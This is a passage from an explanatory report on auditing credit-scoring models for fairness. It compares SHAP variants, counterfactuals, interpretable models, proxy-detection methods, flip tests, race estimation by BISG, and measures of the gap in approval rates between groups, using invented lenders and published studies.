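To calculate v(S), the software needs the model's output when some inputs are unknown, but the model requires a value for every input. SHAP can fill the gaps in two ways. The interventional version takes the missing values from the whole pool of applicants. The conditional version takes them only from applicants who share the known values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that "interventional" here means changing the model's inputs, not anything in a person's life.

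For example, a simple model might have one input, x1, which is 1 for applicants with a high income and 0 for everyone else. Its output is x1. The model doesn't use group membership, but the reviewer includes group in the SHAP calculation. There are two groups of equal size, and x1 is 1 for 70% of people in group 0 and 30% of people in group 1.

The applicant belongs to group 0 and has a high income, so the output is 1. The average output for everyone is (0.70 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.50, so the difference to divide between income and group is 1 - 0.50 = 0.50. Dividing it requires the expected output for each set of known inputs.

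| What is known about the applicant | Interventional version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Income only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group only | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Income and group | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The versions differ only in the third row. When only the group is known, the interventional version takes incomes from all applicants, and the average stays at 0.50. The conditional version takes them from group 0 alone, where 70% have high incomes.

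With two inputs there are two possible orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes. In the interventional version:

- Income adds 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 if it comes first, and 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 if it comes second. The average is 0.50.
- Group adds 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 if it comes first, and 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 if it comes second. The average is 0.

In the conditional version:

- Income adds 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 if it comes first, and 1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30 if it comes second. The average is 0.40.
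- Group adds 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 if it comes first, and 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 if it comes second. The average is 0.10.

The interventional version is for checking whether the model uses an input. An input that the model never uses always gets zero. But a zero for one applicant doesn't prove that the model never uses the input, because an input it does use also gets zero when the applicant's value matches the baseline. The reviewer has to look at many applicants, or at the list of inputs.

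The conditional version measures whether a person's group helps to predict the model's output. The group gets 0.10 because its members have high incomes more often than other people. This value therefore depends on the applicants as well as the model, and it would fall to zero if the same model were used on a population in which half of each group had high incomes.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an almost identical example to argue against the conditional version. Their model uses only one of two inputs that always match, and for an output of 1 the conditional version gives each input 0.25. They regard this as a mistake because an algorithm's inputs cause its output, so a method that explains the algorithm should give nothing to an input with no effect.

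Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the right version depends on the purpose. They trained a simple model on data from LendingClub, an online lending platform, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value, then set the top ten to their average values one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This result is almost mathematically certain for their kind of model, because the interventional ranking puts first the inputs whose replacement changes the output most. The test confirms that the interventional version describes the model, but it was unlikely to favour the conditional version.

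Chen and colleagues support the conditional version partly with the example of a health model that predicted deaths within five years without using body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of inputs to explain, it received a substantial share of the credit because it is correlated with inputs such as waist size. They suggest that the same effect could reveal a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive characteristic. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes a similar point about redlining, in which lenders avoid certain neighbourhoods and so exclude the racial groups who live there. To use SHAP in this way, a reviewer has to add the protected characteristic to the data, since the model doesn't take it as an input.

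The interventional version runs the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs, as partial dependence does. The conditional version requires a second model of how the inputs relate to one another, which is hard to build when there are many inputs. The two versions give the same values when all the inputs are independent, but inputs in credit data rarely are.

The name "SHAP" is used for both a conditional and an interventional version of the method. According to Janzing and colleagues, the paper that introduced SHAP defined the conditional version but approximated it with the interventional one. A SHAP value of zero for group is evidence against direct use of group under the interventional version, and against indirect dependence on it under the conditional version, so the reviewer should record which version produced the value.

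### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. The reviewer specifies which inputs may change, by how much, and how to compare changes in different inputs. The software then searches for the smallest change that would alter the decision.

Comparing the sizes of changes to different inputs is partly arbitrary. The invented applicant who scored 85 could pass with one more year at the address or half a point more on the payment record. Both inputs run from 0 to 10, so half a point is the smaller change. If payment records come only in whole points, the applicant would need a full point, which makes the two changes equal, and the software may report either one. A good search reports several alternatives, but it may need to compute hundreds or thousands of scores for each applicant.

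Choosing the input in advance is often better for a compliance check, as in the test for the narrow reading of the address policy. That test also takes little compute, since trying all 11 values of Z for every applicant requires 22,000 scores.

Counterfactuals and Shapley values can rank the same inputs differently. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 units of risk together but none separately. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 units each, and the top two reasons listed are missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use alone would remove all 4 units, more than any other single correction. If the record of credit use were wrong, someone reading the list would have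 no reason to check it.

Changing one input at a time has the opposite weakness. If a model applies the same penalty for either or both of two faults, correcting one changes nothing for an applicant who has both. A reviewer who tried only single changes would conclude that neither fault mattered. Testing pairs of inputs solves this case, but 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs. FinRegLab notes that existing tools can measure the importance of individual inputs in complex models but cannot directly identify interactions between them.

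### The case for a model people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should avoid the problem by building interpretable models. Reviewers of such models have no separate explanation to check for fidelity. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, recommends these models for high-stakes decisions wherever possible and rejects the common belief that they are generally less accurate.

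The explainable boosting machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) credits to Microsoft Research, is the best-known modern example. Like gradient boosting, it adds together many small trees, but each tree reads only one input. Together, the trees for an input form a curve that gives the points for each of its values. The model adds the points from all the curves, and developers can also allow a limited number of tables for pairs of inputs. A reviewer can therefore read the exact effect of years at an address from one curve, without choosing a baseline or neighbourhood. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) identifies one other promising recent design, penalised logistic tree regression, which feeds the results of very short decision trees into a traditional scoring formula.

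A less drastic option is to keep gradient boosting but add a monotonicity constraint, which allows the score only to rise, or only to fall, as a given input increases. During training, the software rejects any branch of a tree that would break this rule. If a policy requires that a better payment record never count against an applicant, the constraint guarantees compliance for every possible applicant, whereas a reviewer using partial dependence or individual curves can check only the cases they try. The rest of the model remains as hard to interpret as before.

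Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much monotonicity constraints reduce a model's predictive performance. He trained models with and without them on five public datasets, using three gradient boosting programs. The relative loss of AUC ranged from about zero to 2.9%. On the two largest datasets, with 150,000 and more than a million loans, the average losses were 0.2% and 0.1%. The largest loss was on data about Polish companies, where he constrained 41 of 64 inputs. The constraints also increased the error in the predicted probabilities of bankruptcy for these companies by about 13% on a standard measure. A lender that uses predicted probabilities to set interest rates should therefore check their accuracy separately from how well the model ranks applicants.

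### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Explainable boosting machines appear to predict almost as well as ordinary gradient boosting. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared several models on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine had an average AUC of 0.9188, slightly above two popular gradient boosting programs, LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168). Its lead came from the 16 artificial datasets. The published averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001 on the other 24.

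Table foundation models are tougher competition. They are large neural networks trained in advance on many tables of data. A user gives one of them a set of past cases, and it predicts new ones without further training. TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, includes both kinds of model and ranks them by Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess. A 400-point lead means that one model should beat the other on about 91% of datasets. The figures below come from *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report from November. For each model, the last column gives the average percentage by which its error would have to fall to match the best model on each dataset.

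| Model | Type | Elo score | Error reduction by the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Interpretable | 988 | 33.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Interpretable | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM | Gradient boosting | 1,410 | 17.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Table foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |

By the Elo formula, LightGBM should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 71% of datasets, and TabPFN-3.5 should beat it on about 97%. Judging by the last column, LightGBM usually wins by a small margin and TabPFN-3.5 by a larger one. The first three models in the table were carefully tuned. At default settings, the explainable boosting machine scored 1,192, about the same as LightGBM (1,184) and XGBoost (1,209).

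Rankings across many datasets may not hold for a particular one. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) used health survey answers to predict heart disease. The explainable boosting machine reached an AUC of 0.843, the same as XGBoost and 0.001 below TabICL, a foundation model for tabular data. The boosting machine scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

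*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics were a poor guide to which method would do best. A lender that finds one interpretable model inaccurate has therefore learned little about how accurate the others would be. Some methods that search for the simplest possible model took much longer to train.

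The case for post hoc tools is still strong in some situations. A bank that buys its model from a supplier can't replace it with a readable one, but it may be able to run test cases through it. On some data, a complex model may be accurate enough to benefit applicants as well as the lender, because a lender with more accurate scores refuses fewer people who would have repaid. A reviewer would also need some summary of an explainable boosting machine with 300 inputs, because it has 300 curves.

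For a lender that builds its own model, though, the results on accuracy support trying interpretable models first. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a short decision tree, then trying additive models such as the explainable boosting machine, and only then more complex models, measuring the improvement at each step. The lender then knows how much accuracy it would lose on its own data by choosing the interpretable model.

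### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Suitable method | What the method cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the model's accuracy depend on? | Permutation importance | Whether an input helps or hurts applicants, or reverses decisions without improving accuracy |
| Does the score move in the expected direction as an input rises? | Partial dependence with individual curves | That no exception exists among untested cases; only a monotonicity constraint guarantees this |
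| Roughly what rule does the model follow? | Surrogate model | How the model treats applicants for whom the surrogate gives a different answer |
| What mattered in cases similar to this one? | LIME | What matters outside the chosen neighbourhood |
| Does the model use this input, and how much did it add for this applicant? | Interventional SHAP | Whether the inputs it uses stand in for a characteristic it never reads |
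| Does group membership carry information about the output? | Conditional SHAP, with group added to the data | Whether the model reads group membership directly |
| Would a different value have reversed the decision? | Counterfactual explanation | Effects that appear only when other inputs change too, unless the reviewer tests combinations |
| What exactly does the model do with each input? | Interpretable model | Why the pattern exists in the data, and whether the law allows the lender to use it |

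## Checking for forbidden inputs and their stand-ins

A protected characteristic can affect a model's decisions directly, as an input, or indirectly, through other inputs that carry the same information. To check for both, reviewers go through the list of inputs, measure how well those inputs predict which group a person belongs to, and then test whether the decisions depend on that information.

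### Reviewing the list of inputs

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people connected with fair lending in the United States, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. According to one vendor, most firms first ask whether each input is a protected characteristic and whether it is intuitively connected with creditworthiness. A regulator said that lenders often sort inputs into red, yellow and green lists. Models may not use red inputs, yellow inputs need further analysis, and green inputs have a clear and defensible connection with credit.

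The invented lender's score is 10P + 5Z, where P is payment record and Z is years at the current address. Group membership would be red and payment record green. Years at the current address would probably be yellow, because members of group B move house more often.

Checking the list of a model's inputs takes little effort and catches the worst mistakes, but it relies on the inputs' names and the reviewer's intuition. For example, a supplier's "stability index" may contain an applicant's address history. Lenders therefore also test whether any inputs correlate strongly with a protected characteristic.

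### Predicting group membership from the inputs

Suppose 700 of the invented lender's 1,000 applicants in group A have lived at their address for at least five years, compared with 250 of the 1,000 in group B. A reviewer who guessed group A for everyone with at least five years, and group B for everyone else, would classify 1,450 of the 2,000 applicants correctly, or 72.5%. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so time at address (Z) carries some information about group.

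Testing inputs one at a time can miss information that only a combination reveals. For example, a town might have a northern and a southern district, where everyone in group A lives and works in the same district and everyone in group B commutes to the other. If half of each group lives in the north, neither home district nor work district alone helps predict a person's group, but the two together identify it with certainty.

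To find such combinations, a reviewer can train a second model to predict each person's group from all the inputs, then test it on people who were not in its training data. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, did this with Boston-area mortgage application records. Her model predicted whether applicants were older than the local median age with an AUC of 0.84, and predicted their marital status with an AUC of 0.90. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects both characteristics.

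Gillis also tested whether removing the most likely stand-ins for race solves the problem. She trained one model to predict default without using race, and another without using race or the ten inputs most correlated with it. The difference in median predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers was smaller in the second model but did not disappear. The defaults were simulated because the dataset covers applications but not repayment, so the result is better evidence that a gap can remain than of how large it would be at a real lender.

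Gillis also writes that ordinary mortgage data identify Black borrowers more accurately than postcodes do, which would make postcodes an overrated proxy. But the article reports AUCs of 0.86 for postcode areas and 0.79 for the mortgage data, which implies the opposite. Either the two figures are swapped in the article or the claim is wrong.

A high AUC shows that a model could work out people's group from its inputs, but it may not use that information. A second model can predict almost any characteristic if it has enough inputs, so a rule against every input that helps predict one would forbid most machine learning.

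### What makes something a proxy

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives an exact definition of when a model uses a proxy for a protected characteristic. A calculation inside the model must be strongly associated with the characteristic and also influence the model's output. The calculation may be a single input, a yes-or-no test in a decision tree or a sum of several terms.

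For a calculation X and a group G, the association is:

d(X, G) = 1 − [H(X|G) + H(G|X)] / H(X, G)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(X|G) is the uncertainty that remains about X for someone who knows G, H(G|X) is the reverse, and H(X, G) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 if X and G are unrelated and 1 if each completely determines the other.

To measure influence, the reviewer replaces the calculation's value for one applicant with its value for a randomly chosen one and leaves everything else unchanged. The influence is the share of these swaps that change the decision. She sets minimums for both association and influence, and any calculation that reaches both counts as a proxy in use.

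In a hypothetical town, group A lives in two postcodes and group B in two others, all of equal size. One lender approves only applicants from group A's postcodes. Its postcode test has an association of 1 with group and an influence of 0.5 on the decision, so it is a proxy. A second lender approves only applicants from one postcode of each group, because it has branches there. Its test also has an influence of 0.5, but its association with group is 0, so it is not a proxy, even though it uses the same input and that input reveals every applicant's group.

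The calculation "five years or more at the address" (Z) has an association with group of only 0.08, but it identifies the right group 72.5% of the time. Its influence depends on the applicant's payment record. Changing Z can reverse the decision for someone with a record of 7 but not for someone with a record of 3. Whether Z counts as a proxy depends on the minimum values the reviewer has chosen.

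Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and the hiring model rejects anyone with a career gap of six to twelve months. The gap appears in the CVs of 100 women and 10 men. Its association with sex is only 0.03 because most women have no gap, even though most people with one are women. Suppose also that 90 of the women recently took maternity leave and that 80 of those 90 have the gap. Its association with recent maternity leave is then 0.43. A reviewer who tested only for sex could easily approve this model, although it rejects 80 of the 90 women who recently took maternity leave.

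| Calculation in the invented models | Characteristic | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Full postcode | Group | 0.50 |
| Whether the postcode is one of group A's | Group | 1.00 |
| Whether the postcode has a branch | Group | 0 |
| Five or more years at the address | Group | 0.08 |
| Career gap of six to twelve months | Sex | 0.03 |
| Career gap of six to twelve months | Recent maternity leave | 0.43 |

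The choice of characteristic matters in marketing too. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper by the same researchers, applies the definition to a shop that uses purchases to work out which customers are pregnant.

Scores on this scale are often low. When Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on a small set of Japanese credit decisions, the tree first tested whether the applicant was unemployed, and unemployment had an association with sex of 0.02. A reviewer therefore cannot treat 0.1 as low without comparing it with the scores of other inputs, and she should choose her minimum values before she sees the results.

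### Finding proxies inside a model

Datta and colleagues measure calculations inside the model because a developer can hide a proxy from anyone who sees only the decisions. They describe a bank that infers race from postcodes, then disguises this by offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. In a simple version, half the applicants in every postcode are keen to borrow. The bank approves the keen applicants in group A's postcodes and the reluctant ones in group B's. It therefore approves 50% of each group, but its offers to group B go to people who will probably decline them. The postcode test inside the model still has an association of 1 with race and an influence of 0.5 on the decision.

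The researchers also tried their method on a standard American dataset of about 48,000 people. They removed sex from the data and trained a decision tree to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, treating a high predicted income as loan approval. The tree's first test used relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife". Their software identified this proxy for sex, then replaced part of the tree with a constant to bring the proxy's influence below the chosen limit. Such repairs usually make a model somewhat less accurate.

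Software cannot decide whether a proxy is acceptable, so Datta and colleagues leave that judgement to a person. They suggest that a lender might justify using unemployment because it is relevant to the ability to repay, but that relationship status in the income data would probably be unacceptable. For US consumer credit, the reviewer would also need the evidence of intent that the revised Regulation B requires.

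The method needs full access to the model, which a firm that buys its model from a supplier may not have. The researchers' software handles linear models, decision trees, random forests and rule lists, but large neural networks contain too many calculations to examine in this way. The software can also miss a proxy spread over many terms that each have little influence alone. A developer who knows how the software divides up a model could write the model to evade it.

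A reviewer without access to the model's internal structure can use a cruder check. She can measure how well each input predicts group membership, then use permutation importance or interventional SHAP, or rerun cases with changed inputs, to see which of the predictive inputs affect the output. This would flag postcodes at both imaginary lenders above, so she would still have to find out which postcodes each lender favours.

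### The flip test

The basic check for disparate treatment is the flip test, in which the reviewer changes only the protected characteristic and sees whether the decision changes.

The invented lender's score passes the test for all 2,000 applicants despite approval rates of 60% and 40%, and it would pass however large the gap was. If a model doesn't use the characteristic, the test only confirms what the list of inputs already shows. The test is more useful when the characteristic is an input, or when a supplier won't disclose its model's inputs.

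A reviewer could also change other inputs that tend to differ between the groups. For example, an applicant from group B with a payment record of 7 and three years at her address scores 85. Members of group A have lived at their addresses three years longer on average. Adding three years would raise her score to 100, and the lender would approve her. But the reviewer would then be assuming that the difference in years is part of what it means to belong to a group. If the reviewer also changed payment records, which differ slightly between the groups, the reviewer would be assuming that the lender should ignore some differences in how people repay.

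### What flipping race showed in a recidivism study

Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, applied a flip test to models that took race as an input. He trained four types of model on data from the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, to predict whether people released from prison would reoffend. He then changed white people's recorded race to Black and Black people's recorded race to white. In the table, a better prediction means a change from "will reoffend" to "will not reoffend".

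| Model | White people changed to Black: better / worse | Black people changed to white: better / worse | All changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13 / 15 | 27 / 14 | 69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 265 / 0 | 0 / 354 | 619 |
| Random forest | 136 / 153 | 208 / 184 | 681 |
| Gradient boosting | 230 / 48 | 84 / 355 | 717 |

The paper gives the dataset size as 250,000, but the results for each model add up to 25,750 people, so the first figure is probably a mistake. Flipping race changed between 0.3% and 2.8% of predictions, based on the smaller total.

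Joshi analysed the changes with McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in one direction significantly outnumber changes in the other. They did for linear discriminant analysis and gradient boosting, but not for logistic regression or the random forest. Because the first two models gave better predictions to people recorded as Black, he concluded that they were "not discriminatory" and might instead show reverse discrimination.

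McNemar's test is the wrong tool for deciding whether a model treats people differently by race. The random forest passed although race determined its predictions for 681 people, because about as many of those predictions improved as got worse. It would also have passed if 5,000 predictions had improved and 5,000 had got worse. A better prediction for one person does not compensate another who receives a worse one because of her race. For disparate treatment, the number of changed predictions matters more than their balance, and any number above zero shows that the model used race.

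Joshi's conclusion about the other two models also depends on counting only harm to Black people as discrimination. US discrimination law protects white people too, so a court could treat a prediction that got worse because someone was white as disparate treatment.

The flip test kept criminal records and everything else fixed, so even a model whose predictions didn't change could disadvantage one race through other inputs. Joshi also found that all four models predicted that white people would not reoffend more often than they did for Black people, by 2.3 to 6.4 percentage points. Joshi acknowledges that different definitions of fairness led to different conclusions, and calls for stricter definitions.

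In two of the models, race improved the predictions for Black people while the overall results still favoured white people. The models may have used race to correct for other inputs that overstated Black people's risk. If so, removing race would have widened the gap.

### The case against judging models by their inputs

Gillis uses the term "the input fallacy" for the belief that controlling an algorithm's inputs will stop it from discriminating. She argues that controlling inputs made more sense when lenders considered only a few facts about each applicant, and that regulators should now test algorithms' outcomes.

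Her first objection is that a model can recover an excluded characteristic from other inputs, as her predictions of age and marital status suggest. Excluding proxies as well creates a second difficulty, because most inputs that predict default also correlate with some protected characteristic. A postcode may reveal race, but it may also reflect local house prices that affect default, and usually nobody can separate the two.

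Removing a characteristic can also make a model less fair. In one of Gillis's simulations, ability is equally common in both racial groups and reduces the risk of default, but the lender can see only whether applicants went to college. Colleges discriminate against minority applicants, so fewer of them attend. A model that ignores race therefore overestimates the risk of minority borrowers who didn't go to college. A model that uses race can treat not having gone to college as weaker evidence of low ability for these borrowers, so its predictions for the two groups are closer together.

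Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found a related problem at a US online lending platform whose model excluded race and gender. They examined 79,251 loans from 2019 and had access to all the inputs the platform used. If interest rates had matched risk, loans to different groups should have been about equally profitable. But loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for their level of risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that Black borrowers paid too little.

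The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs, again without race or gender. Their model overestimated the risk of women and underestimated that of Black borrowers. Adding race and gender corrected the errors, but the researchers note that a lender who did this would break the law. A flip test would have found nothing wrong with either the platform's model or theirs. The results show that excluding race can help a disadvantaged group as well as harm it, which supports Gillis's view that someone has to measure the effect.

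Gillis also opposes limiting models to a list of approved inputs. If the list contained only traditional inputs, such as credit scores and income, people without a credit history would still be unable to get credit, even if their rent payments showed that they were reliable.

The main reply is that the law itself is concerned with inputs. *Big Data and Discrimination* traces the input approach to the view that discrimination law mainly targets formal or intentional discrimination, which is how federal regulators now read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If a lender gives applicants in group A ten extra points for being in group A, that is disparate treatment even if both groups end up with the same approval rate, so testing outcomes alone would miss it.

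Others want better tests of inputs. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes an "Input Accountability Test" based on US employment law. As Gillis describes it, the test divides each input into a part that predicts the outcome and a part that does not. If the second part correlates with a protected characteristic, the developer must exclude the input. The invented lender would measure how much of Z predicts repayment, then check whether the rest differs between groups A and B. Group B's frequent moves could cause such a difference, and the lender would then have to exclude Z even if it helped to predict repayment.

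Gillis gives strong evidence that excluding forbidden inputs doesn't prove a model treats groups fairly. The inputs are still worth checking, because a lender that uses race as an input can break the law whatever the outcomes are. Datta and colleagues' definition also addresses part of her objection, since it covers group information that the model reconstructs internally.

### Where group data come from

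All the statistical checks above require data on who belongs to which group. The most direct way to get this data is to ask people. US mortgage lenders have to request applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, but the law generally forbids lenders to collect this information for other consumer loans. People may also decline to answer, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

Lenders without this information usually estimate race by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. The method starts with the racial breakdown of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

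P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 70% to group A. The applicant's neighbourhood contains 0.3% of all members of group B and 0.1% of all members of group A. Multiplying gives 0.0009 for B and 0.0007 for A, so the applicant has a 56% chance of belonging to group B.

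The reviewer can assign this applicant to group B, with a 44% chance of being wrong, or count her as 0.56 of a member of group B and 0.44 of a member of group A. Coots and colleagues used probabilities for race and for gender (the latter estimated from first names), then repeated their analysis with the most likely label. The results were similar, but both analyses relied on the same estimates.

Errors in the labels can make a gap look smaller or larger. If BISG misclassified a random 20% of each group at the invented lender, the measured approval rates would be 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of the true 20. But the errors are unlikely to be random, because the method relies on addresses. Suppose it mistook 200 members of group B for members of group A because they lived in mostly group A neighbourhoods, and the lender had approved 60% of those 200. The approval rate for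 the rest of group B would be 35%, and the measured gap would be 25 points.

BISG is especially unreliable for testing whether postcode is a proxy for race. It estimates race partly from a person's address, so postcodes will tend to predict its estimates better than they predict people's actual race. Even a small sample of self-reported data would let the reviewer check the estimates.

Many lenders adopted BISG after the CFPB indicated in a white paper that they could use it to test for discrimination. Black and colleagues found that firms took this as tacit approval but were still nervous about collecting real data. One engineer said firms tested mostly for race and sex discrimination and had little interest in other protected characteristics because regulators accepted what they were doing.

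In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as racial origin and health. The AI Act originally had an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, widened that exception. A new Article 4a also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and the organisations that use them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

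A firm may process sensitive data for this purpose only when strictly necessary, and must first consider whether synthetic or other non-sensitive data would do. It must also replace names with codes, control access, limit sharing and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Europe's data protection authorities had asked for narrow limits of this kind in January 2026, as National Law Review reported. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the amendment permits firms to look for bias but does not require them to. To check for ethnic bias, a lender that has never recorded its applicants' ethnic origin would still have to ask them or estimate it.

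## Tracing a gap between groups and looking for a fairer model

Once a lender knows or has estimated each applicant's group, it can measure the gap in results between groups and trace it to particular inputs. Knowing which inputs produced a gap is less helpful for shrinking it than lenders long assumed, because changing a model's inputs usually means training a new model, which may produce a gap of its own.

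### Two measures of a gap

The invented lender approves 40% of group B and 60% of group A, so its adverse impact ratio is 0.67. Equal approval rates would give a ratio of 1. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study of US lending models, reports that many lenders use 0.8 as a benchmark and that some aim for 0.9 internally, but no set standard exists.

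The ratio depends on the pass mark. Suppose the lender lowered its pass mark from 90 to 60 and then approved 84% of group A and 69% of group B. The ratio would rise to 0.82, above the common benchmark, even though no applicant's score had changed. The ratio can also look reassuring when nearly everyone passes. If the approval rates are 98% and 94%, the ratio is 0.96, but the lender refuses members of the second group three times as often.

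The standardised mean difference avoids the pass mark by comparing the scores themselves:

standardised mean difference = (average score of group A − average score of group B) / standard deviation of all scores

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. The invented lender's average scores are 100 for group A and 80 for group B. If the standard deviation is 40, dividing the 20-point gap by it gives 0.5. Blattner and colleagues describe 0.5 as a medium to large disparity and put acceptable values nearer 0.2. This measure suits a lender that has not yet chosen a pass mark, but it also counts differences between applicants who score far from the eventual pass mark.

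Neither measure accounts for who repays. Academic researchers often prefer to compare error rates, such as how often a model rejects people in each group who would have repaid. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a 2021 review written partly by employees of lending and software companies, points out that US courts and regulators have generally looked at differences in favourable outcomes instead. It warns that a lender choosing models by error rates alone could worsen its results on the traditional measures.

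### Dividing the gap among the inputs

When a score is a weighted sum of inputs, the gap between two groups' average scores is exactly the sum of the inputs' contributions. Each input contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages for that input.

| Input | Group A average | Group B average | Difference | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
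| Payment record (P) | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 points |
| Years at address (Z) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 15 points |
| Total | | | | | 20 points |

Years at the address therefore account for 75% of the gap. Interventional SHAP gives the same answer if the reviewer averages each input's SHAP values within each group and subtracts one group's average from the other's. The baseline cancels out in this subtraction, but it can matter in models where inputs interact.

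This breakdown applies only to the gap in average scores. The gap in approval rates also happens to be 20 percentage points, but it depends on how many people score close to the pass mark, so years at the address may not account for 75% of it.

### Dropping an input and retraining

The obvious next step is to remove the input that contributes most to the gap. In a drop-one analysis, the lender removes one input at a time, retrains the model and checks whether the gap shrinks without much loss of accuracy. This is a traditional way to look for a less discriminatory alternative, which is a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap.

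Suppose the invented lender also records W, the number of years in the current job, capped at 10. The original training procedure gave W no weight because Z already supplied most of the same information about repayment. When the lender removes Z and retrains, the procedure turns to W, and the new score is 10P + 4W. People who move house often also tend to change jobs, so the groups' averages differ by 2.5 years on W. The new gap is:

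10 × 0.5 + 4 × 2.5 = 15 points

Removing the input that accounted for 75% of the gap reduced the gap by only 25%. The explanation of the old score was correct, but it could not be used to predict what the training procedure would use in place of that input. A reviewer who gave everyone the same value of Z without retraining the model would calculate a gap of 5 points and expect a far larger improvement than the lender would get.

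Drop-one analysis also tests only whether to keep or remove an input, but the lender could instead keep Z and halve its weight. The accuracy figures below are invented, like the scores.

| Score | Gap in average score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10P + 5Z (original) | 20 points | 0.75 |
| 10P + 4W (Z removed) | 15 points | 0.74 |
| 10P + 2.5Z (half the weight on Z) | 12.5 points | 0.74 |

Halving the weight reduces the gap more than removing the input does, and both changes lower accuracy by the same amount. A full comparison would use the standardised mean difference, since the three scores have different spreads. A person can find a fairer model like this by hand when there are two or three inputs, but the lender needs software to search for one when there are hundreds.

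### An independent test of explanation tools

Companies that sell explanation tools rarely submit them to outside testing. The main exception is the study by Blattner and colleagues, which FinRegLab ran with Stanford University researchers. They published early results on fairer models in a short 2022 paper of the same name and updated the full study in July 2023. The study is now partly a historical record because both the tools and federal rules on disparate impact have had years to change.

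Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers added their own versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. They kept the companies' individual results anonymous, so a lender cannot use the study to choose a product. The study's funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's charitable centre.

The data came from one of the three large US credit bureaus and covered just over 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted whether an applicant would seriously default on any credit card within two years. About 15% of those with a known outcome did. The researchers estimated race from names and addresses, then compared Black and Hispanic applicants, whom they called the minority group, with non-Hispanic white applicants.

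They trained four models: two simple ones that used 44 inputs and two complex ones that used all 652. The ratios below use approval thresholds chosen to target a predicted default rate of 5% among approved applicants.

| Model | Inputs | AUC | Adverse impact ratio | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
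| Gradient boosting (XGBoost) | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

The larger neural network looks much fairer than logistic regression when measured by the ratio, but almost the same when measured by the standardised difference. Four of the companies also supplied their own models, which had ratios between 0.68 and 0.73. All these gaps are probably larger than those of models in commercial use, which lenders revise repeatedly to reduce disparities.

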